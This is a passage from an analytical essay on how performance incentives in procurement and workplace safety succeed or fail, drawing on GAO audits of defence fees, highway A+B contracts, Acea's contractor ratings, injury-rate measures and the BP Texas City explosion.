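Contractors didn't need to game the measure to collect these fees. The department kept the schedules and paid the bills, so it knew the programmes were late and over budget, and its officials awarded the high marks. More honest reporting by contractors would have changed little. Gill (2011), in *Why Didn't the DoD Defend their FDO's Listed in GAO Report 06-66?*, describes the audit as an indictment of how the department ran its contracts and of the officials who set the fees.

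The criteria are partly to blame. On one Navy shipbuilding contract, half of the award fee, or $28 million, depended on things like how responsive the contractor was to officials and whether its paperwork arrived on time. A contractor could do all of that well and still deliver the ship late. A contractor that moved good managers from the shipyard to the paperwork would be neglecting the shipbuilding, but the audit doesn't establish that any contractor did this.

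Lenient scoring also seems to have mattered. GAO cites earlier research in which many board members started from the full fee and deducted money for specific failures, instead of starting from zero and adding what the contractor had earned. Many contracts also paid much of the fee for satisfactory work, although the regulations said award fees were meant to motivate excellence.

The department replied that some fee for satisfactory work was fair. This is reasonable for contracts that reimburse costs. About 60% of those with award fees had no other fee, so a contractor on one of them that did exactly what it had promised would otherwise have made no profit. GAO suggested paying for satisfactory work through a separate base fee of up to 3% of the contract's value. The department's argument is much weaker for fixed-price contracts, where the price already includes a normal profit, yet six of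 the eight in the sample offered at least half of the award fee for satisfactory work.

Officials may also have wanted something other than what the fee was supposed to reward, as in one of Kerr's explanations. GAO says the department's customers tolerate overruns and delays to get a high-performance weapon.

The audit is stronger evidence that fees didn't follow results than that fees had no effect on performance. Officials believed that the fees had improved performance on 77% of the contracts, but the department had never compared contracts with and without the fees. Overruns also had causes outside contractors' control, including unrealistic estimates and changing requirements, so a contractor might have done good work on a programme that was bound to be late.

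In the Airborne Laser, a missile-defence programme, officials did tie the fee to a result. The contractor had received 95% of the available award fee despite delays and rising costs. In 2002 officials rewrote the plan so that the fee depended on a successful demonstration by December 2004. The contractor missed the deadline and received none of the $73.6 million fee. The new fee tracked the outcome, but it didn't produce a working laser. In 2004 the government raised the contract's cost ceiling from about $2 billion to $3.6 billion and gave the contractor over three more years.

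### Incentive fees did little to control costs

Incentive fees leave officials less room for generosity, because a formula cuts the fee when costs rise. Contractors had overrun the target price, or expected to, on 52% of the 27 contracts that had incentive fees but no award fees. GAO also cites studies since the 1960s, including some from Harvard University and the RAND Corporation, that found such fees don't reliably control costs. One reason is that contractors often care more about winning future contracts than about earning a slightly larger fee.

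The 52% is hard to interpret without knowing how realistic the targets were. If targets were equally likely to be too high or too low, about half of the contracts would overrun even if every contractor worked hard. Officials got the best result with the Patriot Advanced Capability-3 missile, saving $42 million on an early production contract. They had a cost model from the previous contract and knew fairly well what the missile should cost. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a buyer with this knowledge can also use stronger incentives, because it has less reason to fear overpaying an efficient firm.

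Even when a formula sets the fee, the buyer can change the terms later. On a contract to destroy chemical weapons, the Army promised an incentive fee for meeting milestones. When the contractor missed one, the Army moved the date by 14 months and offered it 80% of the fee for meeting the new one. The department blamed unforeseen technical problems that no contract could have prevented. If so, the original fee had little chance of working, and the second offer was a sensible way to get the work moving again. But other contractors could learn from it that the buyer may extend a deadline they miss.

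### New rules and late fighters

The department issued a new policy on award fees in March 2006, and later that year Congress told it to link fees to outcomes. GAO's *Using Award and Incentive Fees Appropriately* reports that the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, which sets purchasing policy for the whole government, issued its own guidance. It also reports that Congress cut the Joint Strike Fighter's budget by almost $65 million in one year because the programme had rolled over fees. In 2009 a change to the federal purchasing regulations banned rolling over award fees and limited the award for satisfactory work to half the amount available.

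The Joint Strike Fighter is now in service as the F-35. GAO reported in September 2025 that the programme had recently paid contractors such as Lockheed Martin, which builds the aircraft, hundreds of millions of dollars in incentive fees that were supposed to improve on-time delivery. Contractors could earn some of the fee even when an aircraft was up to 60 days late. Defense One's *The jets were late. Lockheed got on-time bonuses anyway* (2025) quotes GAO's finding that the programme paid these fees while both the share of late aircraft and the average delay grew.

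The military news site Task & Purpose reports that until 2022, most F-35s were on time or less than a month late on average, but that 89 out of 98 were late in 2023 and all 110 were late in 2024, by an average of 238 days. An aircraft with that average delay would have had to arrive almost six months sooner to earn any on-time fee, so the incentive had disappeared, as it does for the radar once its cost exceeds $125 million.

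When it became clear that no aircraft would be on time, the programme tied Lockheed Martin's fees to other parts of the work, giving it what GAO calls a "second chance". This closely resembles rollover, but the 2009 ban covers award fees and these were incentive fees. The programme may have got something useful for the money, but the contractor learned that it could miss the delivery dates and still earn the fee. Bloomberg's *F-35 Program Still Over-Promises, Under-Delivers, GAO Says* (2025) reports that GAO judged the fees largely ineffective at holding Lockheed Martin and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney to their delivery dates.

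There is no sign of gaming here either. Lockheed Martin didn't have to make late aircraft look punctual, because the contract allowed some lateness and the buyer changed the terms when delays exceeded the allowance. GAO advised the programme to reconsider how it uses fees in future contracts and to align them better with the production results it wants.

### Paying road builders by the day

Time incentives have a better record in road building. Highway works delay thousands of drivers, and a contractor normally has no reason to care about that. Some highway departments therefore use A+B contracts, which they award by a score combining the price with the number of days the contractor promises to take.

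Suppose a state values each day of disruption at $15,000. One firm offers to repair a road for $10 million in 200 days, and another for $10.6 million in 140 days. Adding $15,000 for each day gives the slower firm a score of $13 million and the faster one $12.7 million, so the faster firm wins. The state pays $600,000 more, and drivers avoid 60 days of disruption worth $900,000.

The winner also needs a reason to keep its promise. If it pays $15,000 for each day it is late and earns $15,000 for each day it is early, it treats the drivers' time as its own money. A lower penalty lets firms game the bidding. At $5,000 a day, a firm that needs 140 days could promise 100, improve its score by $600,000, and then pay only $200,000 for finishing 40 days late.

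*Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives* (Lewis and Bajari, 2011) compared similar highway contracts that the California Department of Transportation awarded with and without A+B between 2003 and 2008. Contractors finished 30 to 40% faster under A+B, and the gain to commuters was larger than the increase in the cost of the work. Using a model of how firms bid, Lewis and Bajari estimated that switching all of the standard contracts to the most efficient version of A+B would produce a gain of nearly 22% of the contracts' total value, or $1.14 billion.

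The comparison of actual contracts is the stronger evidence, though the department chose which projects got the incentive and may have picked those that were easiest to speed up. The 22% figure depends on the model and its assumed value for commuters' time.

The estimated gain from faster work assumes that the road lasts as long. Holmström and Milgrom's homeowner avoided a bonus for punctuality because the contractor would have taken less care in order to earn it, and she couldn't measure care. A highway department has less of this problem because its engineers can test the thickness and smoothness of a new surface and refuse to pay for bad work. Defects that appear only after several winters are harder to police, and if haste causes many of them, the estimate is too high.

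Road contracts also differ from weapons contracts in ways that should help performance pay work. The finishing date is easy to verify, each day counts for the same amount, and builders use familiar methods. Several firms usually compete for the work. In Laffont and Tirole's theory, competition justifies stronger incentives because it leaves the buyer less uncertain about what the job should cost.

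Lewis and Bajari's *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk* uses daily records from Minnesota of the work contractors planned, the hours they worked and the delays they met. The records show evidence of moral hazard, meaning that contractors put in less effort when someone else bears the cost of delay. A daily penalty exposes contractors to luck, because bad weather can delay even a hard-working crew. But in the paper's simulations, better time incentives brought large gains without adding much to contractors' risk. The maker of a new fighter jet is far less certain when it will finish, so the same kind of penalty would put much more of its income at risk.

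## What happens when a good score earns credit in the next tender?

A buyer can reward good performance with a bonus on the current contract, such as a road builder's time bonus, or by giving a firm with a good record or certificate an advantage in the next tender. Even a small advantage can be worth a lot to a contractor, because European Union procurement of works, goods and services came to about €2.4 trillion in 2011, or 19% of GDP, according to FREE Policy Briefs (2014).

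A good score can earn a firm extra points or a notional price cut, and it can also qualify the firm to bid. Some buyers refuse bids from firms that lack a certificate or an acceptable record, or whose injury rates are too high.

### Bidding on quality as well as price

The theory starts with scoring auctions, in which each firm bids a price and promises a level of quality. The buyer publishes a formula that combines the two, and the best score wins. Che (1993), in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*, worked out how firms bid and which formula serves the buyer best.

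Suppose the city credits each point of quality in its lift tender with *k* dollars, so that a firm offering *q* points at a price *p* scores *kq* − *p*. To reach a score of *S*, the firm has to charge *p* = *kq* − *S*. If the quality costs it *c*(*q*), its profit is

*kq* − *S* − *c*(*q*)

Whatever score the firm aims for, it does best to add points until the next one would cost more than *k*. The credit therefore sets a price for quality, and competition determines only how much the firm charges overall.

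Che found that the best formula sets *k* below what a point is worth to the city. Suppose a point is worth $100,000 to the city. Firm A can supply the first point for $20,000, and each further point costs it $20,000 more than the last. Firm B can supply each point for half as much. The firms' other costs are the same, so the prices here cover only the quality. Firm B guesses the best score that A can afford to offer and just beats it.

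| | Credit of $100,000 per point | Credit of $60,000 per point |
|---|---|---|
| Points offered by A | 5 | 3 |
| Points offered by B, the winner | 10 | 6 |
| B's cost | $550,000 | $210,000 |
| B's price | $800,000 | $300,000 |
| B's profit | $250,000 | $90,000 |
| Value to the city | $1,000,000 | $600,000 |
| Value minus price | $200,000 | $300,000 |

The lower credit gives the city less quality but a better deal, because it brings A's offer closer to B's, so B can't charge as much. The city has to stick to its formula once the bids are in, even if it would then like to buy more quality.

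The buyer must also be able to check what it receives. Otherwise B would promise ten points and deliver none. Asker and Cantillon (2010) assume that the buyer can write quality into the contract and enforce it. Under that assumption, they find that scoring auctions do better than bargaining and often come close to the best possible mechanism. *Properties of scoring auctions* (2008) shows that scoring auctions also beat price-only auctions with a minimum quality standard.

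Real bidders may find scoring auctions harder than the theory assumes. *Bidding on price and quality* (Camboni, Corazzini and colleagues, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which these auctions were less efficient and worth less to the buyer than predicted. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of choosing price and quality together, and suggest that an auction on quality alone may sometimes work better.

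### A certificate that a firm can earn in two ways

Suppose a government offers certified firms a 5% price credit on a $200 million contract. The credit is worth up to $10 million, because a certified firm can bid that much more than an uncertified rival and still rank equally. A firm can earn the certificate by making real improvements, which cost $15 million, or by preparing for the test, which costs $1 million.

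Preparing for the test nets the firm up to $9 million, while real improvement would leave it at least $5 million worse off, so it prepares for the test. If the government doubles the credit to $20 million, real improvement nets $5 million, but test preparation nets $19 million, still $14 million more. Raising the credit further doesn't change this gap, because both routes earn the same certificate and differ only in cost.

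The firm would choose real improvement if it brought more than $14 million in other benefits, such as fewer accidents or lawsuits. The government could also try to catch firms that only prepared for the test and take away their credit. With a credit of $20 million, it would have to catch more than 70% of them before real improvement paid better. With a credit of $10 million, even catching all of them wouldn't be enough, because a firm that couldn't cheat would do better without the certificate.

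The credit is usually worth less than its face value. A certified firm gains no advantage over a rival that also has a certificate, and it gains nothing if it loses the tender. Suppose the certificate raises a firm's chance of winning from 30% to 50%, and the contract would bring a profit of $20 million. The certificate is then worth $4 million, enough to pay for test preparation but not for real improvement. If the certificate counts in five such tenders, it is worth $20 million, and the firm faces the same choice as under the doubled credit.

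The Dutch CO2 Performance Ladder gives a notional price cut of this kind. ProRail, which manages the Dutch railway network, introduced it in 2009 to encourage suppliers to reduce their carbon emissions. It originally had five levels, and a higher level could earn a larger price cut. A company's level depended partly on whether it measured its emissions, set targets, published its progress and took part in joint initiatives. A company can do much of this without emitting any less. Even if certified companies' emissions fell, that wouldn't prove the credit worked, since companies already planning to reduce emissions had the most reason to apply.

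### An Italian utility starts keeping score

Acea supplies electricity and water to about 1.6 million customers in and around Rome. After several deadly accidents, its managers decided in 2007 to rate the contractors that maintained its power grid. The contracts already included penalties for bad work, but Acea never enforced them because the Italian courts were so slow.

*Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, 2016) examines the results, and a later version (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) describes the system in detail. Acea's engineers visited randomly chosen work sites and marked each item on a list of 136 as compliant or not, leaving out any they couldn't inspect. The items ranged from helmets and warning signs to the quality of materials and the legal status of workers. Each item had a weight between 2 and 10, and a contractor's rating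 was its weighted average compliance over the previous 12 months.

In future tenders, price would count for 75% of the score and the rating for 25%:

score = 0.75 × (1 − price / reserve price) + 0.25 × rating

The reserve price was the most Acea would pay. On a job with a reserve price of €600,000, an extra ten percentage points of rating were worth as much as bidding €20,000 less.

Acea began the new inspections in October 2007 but told contractors only that it was modernising its paperwork. In December it announced that the ratings would count in tenders. Before the announcement, contractors had complied with about 25% of the inspected items. By the first tender under the new formula, in May 2010, they complied with more than 80%, and compliance later settled at around 90%. The table shows the share of compliant items in five of the categories.

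| Category | Before the announcement | After the announcement, before scoring | While ratings counted | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site regularity | 10% | 61% | 84% | 94% |
| Site safety | 31% | 75% | 92% | 96% |
| Execution of the work | 19% | 84% | 97% | 98% |
| Equipment and machinery | 70% | 93% | 96% | 95% |
| Underground works | 40% | 69% | 91% | 89% |

Contractors clearly responded to the weights. Before the announcement, they were more likely to fail the heavily weighted items, and afterwards they were more likely to pass them. But contractors also improved on the lightly weighted items, so they don't seem to have neglected those. This may be because the list was so long. Acea's engineers thought it covered everything that mattered in a contract, which would leave contractors little to neglect.

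Outcomes that the inspectors didn't score also provide some evidence. Delays and cost overruns got no worse. Compared with other utilities, Acea had fewer blackouts after 2007, and time lost to long blackouts fell by about 43 minutes per customer a year. (Andreyanov and colleagues write "hours" at one point, but their data are in minutes, as is the figure they used to estimate that the reduction was worth €6.6 million a year.) In a part of the business where Acea didn't rate contractors, water leakage didn't improve compared with other companies.

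This makes it unlikely that contractors had merely learned to impress inspectors, or that inspectors had become lenient. It doesn't rule out that Acea improved its grid in other ways at the same time, since only one company introduced the ratings. The evidence on accidents is weaker. Andreyanov and colleagues estimate the safety benefit at €3.5 to €5.3 million a year, but they calculate this from the rise in compliance, using an old rule of thumb that links small lapses to deaths, rather than from accident counts.

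### Why better work cost the buyer no more

Andreyanov and colleagues found no statistically significant change in Acea's prices relative to those of other Italian buyers up to the first tender under the new formula, although contractors might have been expected to charge for the extra care. This average combines a fall and a later rise. In the first year or so after the announcement, winning bids fell by about 6% of the reserve price, because firms needed an ongoing contract to be inspected and earn a rating, and so bid low to get work. Once nearly all firms had a high rating, prices rose again by about the same amount.

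The later tenders, in which the ratings did count, also seem to have cost Acea little. Andreyanov and colleagues used a model of bidding to estimate the result if the same firms had competed on price alone. The average winning discount would have been 27.0% of the reserve price instead of 26.8%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The winners' profits were about 12% lower with the ratings.

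Profits can fall because firms differ in quality as well as cost. A careful but expensive firm is no threat to a cheap and careless one in an auction on price alone, but credit for quality makes the careful firm a serious rival, so the cheap firm has to accept a smaller profit. Contractors also couldn't recover what they had already spent on a good rating. If every firm raised its rating from 25% to 90%, none would gain an advantage, but a firm that stayed at 25% would have to lower its bid by about 22% of the reserve price to keep up.

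Unsurprisingly, contractors opposed the system. Its legality was also in doubt, because the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that buyers should judge the bid rather than the bidder. A new management team returned to price-only auctions in June 2011, after just 36 tenders had used the ratings.

Compliance nevertheless stayed at about 90% until at least 2017. The threat of losing the next tender can't explain this, since the ratings no longer counted. But Acea kept inspecting, and it let inspectors stop work after a major violation until the contractor fixed it. Most of the improvement also came before any rating had affected a tender. The Italian case is therefore strong evidence of how contractors behave when they expect credit for good work, but weaker evidence of how they behave after years of receiving it.

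### When officials have to write the ratings

Since the 1990s, American agencies have recorded contractors' past performance for use in later awards. Much of this information is now in the Contractor Performance Assessment Reporting System (CPARS). Officials write the assessments, often about contractors they still work with.

In 2009, GAO's *Federal Contractors* reported that only a small percentage of contracts had a documented assessment of the contractor's performance. Most officials were reluctant to rely on past performance, partly because they doubted the information was reliable. They generally chose contractors based mainly on other factors, such as cost or technical approach.

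The assessments were often poorly supported. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Audits on Assessing Contractor Performance* (2017) describes systemic problems with how the department's officials prepared them. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, officials had improved since 2008 but still wrote assessments late and without sufficient justification. Devex's *USAID enlists AI to fix inconsistent contractor evaluations* reports that in 2019 the inspector general of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, described ratings that seemed to have little to do with what contractors had achieved.

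None of this establishes how inflated the ratings are, but an official has reasons to hesitate before giving a bad one. The official has to justify it in writing and may face a dispute, while the benefit goes mostly to other agencies that might otherwise hire the contractor. The contractor has a strong reason to object, since a rating can decide whether it wins future work. PubKGroup's *CPARS Ratings Subjective or Objective* describes a ruling in which the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals treated the ratings as the government's opinion rather than as purely factual assessments.

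Acea's inspectors had an easier job. They marked specific items as compliant or not, worked in teams that changed every week, and had no pay or promotion to gain from giving high or low marks. Nearly all of Acea's contractors also ended up with high ratings, so mostly high ratings aren't proof of inflation. The blackout data give some independent reason to trust Acea's ratings, but few American contracts have a comparable outside measure.

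### Contractors that vouch for their own security

The Department of Defense also makes cybersecurity a condition for winning many contracts. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) describes how the department has tried to check whether suppliers comply, as a lesson for governments that might give similar credit for AI safety reviews.

At first, suppliers only had to declare that they complied. A false declaration cost almost nothing and earned the same access to contracts as real security, so it was an even cheaper form of test preparation than the one in the example above. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they weren't meeting many of the requirements, including some of the most basic. In a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers, 70% claimed to comply on the basis of their own assessments, but only 13% met the minimum requirements.

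Some suppliers may have misunderstood what the rules required, so the gap doesn't measure dishonesty. A survey is also weaker evidence than an inspection. A 2022 report on audits of 117 suppliers found hundreds of unmet requirements, but that could be only a few per supplier. Still, all the evidence suggests that a supplier's own declaration is a poor guide to its security.

The department had proposed a stricter check after the 2019 audit. Under its plan, called Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, most suppliers would have needed an independent audit before they could win a contract. Suppliers and agencies objected to the burden. Frank Kendall, who later became Secretary of the Air Force, objected that private auditors would decide who could bid, which he thought was the government's job. The department then cut the number of suppliers that would need an audit from 221,286 to 78,085.

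Under the draft rule that Schoemaker describes, the estimated annual cost was about $14,300 for a supplier that assessed itself and $37,000 for one that needed an outside assessment and certificate. Across roughly 80,000 companies, the difference comes to about $1.8 billion a year, not counting spending on better security. This could be a reasonable price if the audits protect valuable secrets, but a fixed cost of $37,000 is a much greater burden for a small workshop than for Boeing, and some small firms may stop bidding.

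### Repeat business and new bidders

Credit for past performance is attractive mainly because it can reward work that no court could assess. A buyer that can't prove in court that a contractor was careless can still prefer another firm next time, as private companies routinely do. In *To discriminate or not to discriminate*, Albano, Cesi and Iozzi analyse the same idea in public procurement, where a buyer that holds repeated tenders may be able to get quality that it can't enforce through the contract.

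Credit in the next tender works as an incentive only if the firm expects enough future tenders. Suppose the lift firm can save $50,000 by skipping inspections, but would lose ten percentage points of rating and have to bid $20,000 lower to win each of its next contracts. Skipping the inspections pays if the firm expects to win only one contract while the low rating lasts, but not if it expects to win three. Acea held dozens of auctions for similar work each year, whereas a navy may order a new class of ship once in decades. A navy with only one or two possible suppliers would also find it hard to turn one away over a bad rating.

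New firms have no record. If Acea had rated them zero, its formula would have required them to underbid a rival rated 90% by 30% of the reserve price to tie. Acea instead gave any firm with fewer than seven inspections in the past year the average rating of the other bidders in the auction. This removes the disadvantage, but it may also tempt a poorly rated firm to return under a new name.

*Past performance and entry in procurement* (Butler, Carbone and colleagues, 2020) found in a laboratory experiment that some ways of rewarding past performance discouraged new suppliers, but that a well-designed scheme need not. At Acea, 36 of the 70 firms that bid before the announcement never bid again, and only three new firms appeared. The number of bids per auction stayed at about 11 because the remaining firms bid more often. The departures were spread over time, with no sharp rise after the announcement,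 so many of the firms may have left for other reasons.

Refusing bids outright is harsher than giving a low score, because a firm shut out of tenders can't improve its record with that buyer. Los Angeles's water and power department can ban a contractor for up to five years if, within a year, it collects three points for breaking contract terms. Todesco's *The Importance of Reputation in Public Contract Bids* explains that the EU has allowed buyers to exclude bidders over past performance since 2014, though Andreyanov and colleagues describe the use of past performance there as essentially barred except for extremely serious misconduct. An official who already hesitates to give a bad rating will probably hesitate even more if the rating could shut the contractor out for years.

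## What happens when the rewarded measure is a safety record?

A buyer that rejects contractors with high injury rates is judging safety by small accidents, because the disasters it fears most are too rare to use for comparing firms. But firms can leave injuries out of their records, and a plant with few injuries in an ordinary year may still be at high risk of an explosion.

### How little a clean year reveals

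Suppose a careful operator of a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, a careless one has a 1 in 100 chance, and the buyer thinks it is equally likely to have hired either. A careful operator then has a 99.9% chance of a year without a disaster, and a careless one has a 99% chance. After one such year, the buyer should put the chance that its operator is careful at 0.999 / (0.999 + 0.99), or 50.2%.

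| Years without a disaster | Chance of this record if careful | Chance of this record if careless | Chance that the operator is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 50.2% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 90.4% | 52.3% |
| 30 | 97.0% | 74.0% | 56.7% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 36.6% | 71.2% |

Even after a century without a disaster, the chance that the operator is careless would be more than one in four. A disaster in the first year would be much stronger evidence, raising that chance from 50% to 91%, but that evidence would come only after the harm was done.

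Without a rival's record for comparison, the buyer would need about 3,000 years without an accident to be 95% confident that the yearly risk was no higher than 1 in 1,000. It could pool the records of 100 plants over 30 years, but only if the plants were alike and stayed that way. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which examined BP's American refineries after a fatal explosion in Texas City, warns that time without an accident doesn't necessarily mean all is well, and may make people complacent.

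A bonus for avoiding disasters has the same weakness. If the operator earns $1 million for each year without one, carelessness reduces its expected bonus by only $9,000. If careful maintenance costs an extra $500,000 a year and the operator would lose nothing else in a disaster, the bonus would have to be about $56 million to make that maintenance worthwhile. A fine for a disaster would have to be just as large and, like the fine in Mirrlees's scheme, might exceed what the operator could pay.

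### Counting injuries instead

Buyers and employers therefore tend to use the recordable injury rate. American employers must keep a log of work-related injuries and illnesses. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) explains that a case belongs in the log if, for example, it leads to days off work, restricted duties, loss of consciousness or medical treatment beyond first aid. The rate is the number of cases per 100 full-time workers, each assumed to work 2,000 hours a year:

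rate = recordable cases × 200,000 / hours worked

A firm with 500 full-time workers and 10 cases has a rate of 2.0. If it leaves out four cases, its rate falls to 1.2. The formula counts a cut that needs stitches the same as a crushed hand. It doesn't count deaths, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation of the Texas City explosion.

For small firms, the rate depends heavily on luck. If the city's lift firm has 20 technicians, a single injury gives it a rate of 5.0. If its long-run rate is 2.0, it will have a year without injuries about two times in three, while a firm twice as dangerous will have one almost half the time. If the city refuses bids from firms with a rate above 3, one broken finger could disqualify the lift firm from its next contract, so it has a strong reason to keep the injury out of the log.

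In 2010, nearly a third of the American manufacturers that did contract work had clients who asked for their injury rates before signing a contract. GAO estimated that 38% of the manufacturers that were asked rewarded their workers for low injury rates, compared with 13% of those that weren't. These requests may have encouraged the rewards, but firm size may also explain part of the difference. Rewards for low rates were more than three times as common among large manufacturers as among small ones, and clients may ask large firms for their rates more often.

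Many insurers also use an employer's injury rate to help set premiums, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator, uses it to choose which workplaces to inspect. A firm that records every injury can therefore pay more for insurance and face more inspections than an equally dangerous firm that doesn't.

### Do safety bonuses hide injuries?

An employer might pay each worker $100 at the end of a year in which nobody reported an injury. GAO calls this a rate-based programme, and estimated that 22% of American manufacturers had one in 2010. Nearly three-quarters of these rewarded workers for having no reported injuries. Behaviour-based programmes, which reward actions such as pointing out a hazard or wearing protective gear, existed at 14% of manufacturers, and some manufacturers had both.

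Several of the experts GAO interviewed thought that rate-based rewards might discourage reporting, especially if an injury is minor and the reward is large. If the whole team loses its bonus when one person reports an injury, that person may also face pressure from colleagues. This is plausible, but only two of the six studies of safety rewards that met GAO's standards looked at reporting, and neither found an effect.

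Those two results are less reassuring than they sound. One study looked only at behaviour-based rewards, which give workers no direct reason to hide an injury. The other looked at rate-based rewards, but it surveyed nurses in two states about how often people at their workplaces reported injuries. Their answers couldn't account for unreported injuries they had never heard about.

Three other studies found that injury rates fell under safety rewards, but they measured success by the injury rate itself, so they couldn't distinguish fewer injuries from fewer reports. One of them compared rate-based rewards with behaviour-based rewards and found a reduction only with the behaviour-based ones. If rate-based rewards had led to widespread hiding of injuries, the measured rate should have fallen under those rewards too, so this is weak evidence against the experts' view.

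Researchers rarely have access to the medical records that would let them check an injury log. OSHA's inspectors do, and in 2009 they began comparing logs with medical records and interviewing workers. By October 2011 they had audited 264 workplaces, and almost half had errors that would have changed the injury rate OSHA used to select workplaces for inspection. But the most common errors were fairly minor, such as listing an injury but miscounting the days off work. OSHA hadn't chosen a representative sample, so the audit can't establish how much under-reporting there was nationally or whether safety rewards caused it.

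The evidence on drug tests is somewhat better. Many employers test workers after an accident, which gives a worker who has used drugs a reason not to report it. Morantz and Mas studied this at a large retail chain and, according to GAO's summary, found signs that testing discouraged workers from reporting minor injuries that were easy to hide. Hiding should affect minor injuries most, because serious ones are harder to conceal.

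How managers treat workers who report injuries may affect reporting more than the bonus does. Three of the four studies that GAO found on the question concluded that workers were more likely to report injuries where the employer took safety seriously and discussed it openly. All four had weaknesses, such as samples that weren't random. If the three are right, a well-run firm may have a higher recorded injury rate than a badly run one with the same number of injuries, and a buyer that prefers low rates may choose the wrong firm.

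### What BP measured at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid escaped from a vent stack and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

Safety engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety means preventing the leaks and equipment failures that can lead to fires and explosions. A refinery can do well on one and badly on the other. The review panel, known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker, found that BP had significantly improved personal safety but mistook falling injury rates for a sign that its processes were safe too.

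According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), half of the bonus at BP's Texas City refinery depended on controlling costs and 10% on safety, and in 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the recordable injury rate. On a $10,000 bonus, up to $5,000 would have depended on costs and $1,000 on the injury rate, and none of it would have rewarded repairing a corroded pipe.

One of BP's measures of process safety was the share of safety tasks, such as repairs recommended after an audit, that staff completed. It fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%. The refinery's process safety manager said the decline came after this measure was removed from the bonus formula in 2003. This is what the theory of neglect predicts, but BP was also under pressure to cut costs in those years, so the change in the formula may not have been the main cause. The measure counted tasks that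 were marked as complete, and consultants warned in January 2005 that staff at the refinery were at high risk of ticking boxes without dealing with the danger.

Leaks and other escapes of material, which are harder to explain away, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. In July 2004, managers told a visiting BP executive that the refinery had its "best ever" recordable injury rate. Three workers died in accidents there that year, but BP's managers still raised the site's bonuses.

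The choice of safety measure was probably not the only cause of the explosion. Cost had five times the weight of safety in the bonus, and in late 2004 BP's refining executives asked for a 25% budget cut. Replacing the injury rate with a better measure would not have removed this pressure to cut costs. The Baker Panel was not asked to find the cause of the explosion, and it couldn't establish whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety work to save costs.

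The injury rate also gave executives false reassurance. They had considered intervening at Texas City, but a senior BP safety official told the CSB that they held back because injury rates had improved. Yet the refinery's own safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months" and that staff weren't reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences.

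The consultants who surveyed the refinery also described a problem with timing. Managers were judged on injuries and budgets during their own time in charge, but the consequences of putting off maintenance might come years later, under somebody else. A manager who expected to move on soon could therefore gain from neglecting the equipment, even if it was certain to fail eventually.

OSHA made a similar mistake. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* quotes a CSB investigator who said that OSHA's focus on workplaces with high injury rates had drawn attention away from rare catastrophes. OSHA had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, despite a series of fatal accidents there.

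### A record year for safety at Transocean

Five years later, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while working for BP. Eleven workers died, nine of them employees of the rig's owner, Transocean. Safety made up a quarter of the formula for Transocean executives' cash bonuses that year. The company measured it by the recordable injury rate and a score for how serious each incident could have been.

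In 2011 Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety by these measures, and it paid part of the safety bonus. After public criticism, it said it regretted the wording, and its senior executives gave their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

A large company can easily have its best safety record in the same year as a disaster. In a company with 20,000 full-time workers, 11 extra cases raise the injury rate by only 0.055 per 100 workers, even if the rate counts deaths. If the rest of the company has 12 fewer minor injuries than the year before, the rate still improves. A measure of how serious incidents could have been should give a disaster more weight, but if it adds up scores for many incidents, a fall in the others can still offset the disaster's score.

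### Evidence that safety can improve

Outside pressure can still make work safer. Levine, Toffel and Johnson tested the effect of inspections in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). California's safety regulator had randomly chosen some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection, so they could compare these with similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. They counted workers' compensation claims, not entries in the employers' logs. Hiding minor injuries would probably not have reduced the cost this much, because serious injuries are more expensive and harder to hide.

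The inspectors looked at working conditions and could order changes, so the result doesn't show that paying for a low injury rate would work as well. It also concerns ordinary injuries, and even a large trial would include too few disasters to show whether inspections prevent them.

OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs reward good safety management by exempting members from routine inspections. To join, a workplace needs an exemplary safety system and a relatively low injury rate. To stay in, it must keep its average rate below its industry's for at least one of the most recent three years. Members are therefore likely to report low rates even if joining does not improve safety.

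Luck alone could produce much of the difference. Suppose 1,000 equally safe workplaces average three injuries a year each, and a programme admits those that had no more than one last year. It would admit about 200 workplaces, with an average of 0.75 injuries, 75% below the average for all 1,000. The next year, those 200 would average three again. This effect should be smaller in OSHA's programme, because OSHA also examines how a workplace manages safety. A fair test would still have to follow members and similar non-members over several years, using records that employers don't control.

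Membership can also give employers a reason to under-report. A workplace with too many recorded injuries could lose its exemption, and without routine inspections there is less chance that anyone will check its log. OSHA can still inspect members after a death, a serious injury or a complaint. In 2011 it banned members from rewarding workers for low injury rates, and officials in one region estimated that almost 20% of members there had programmes that broke the new rule.

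OSHA suggests rewarding workers for safety activities instead. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) lists its examples, including T-shirts for safety committee members, modest rewards for suggestions and a party when everyone has completed safety training. Workers don't lose these rewards by reporting an injury, but they could still earn them by making trivial suggestions or sitting through training without learning much.

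### What a safety score can show

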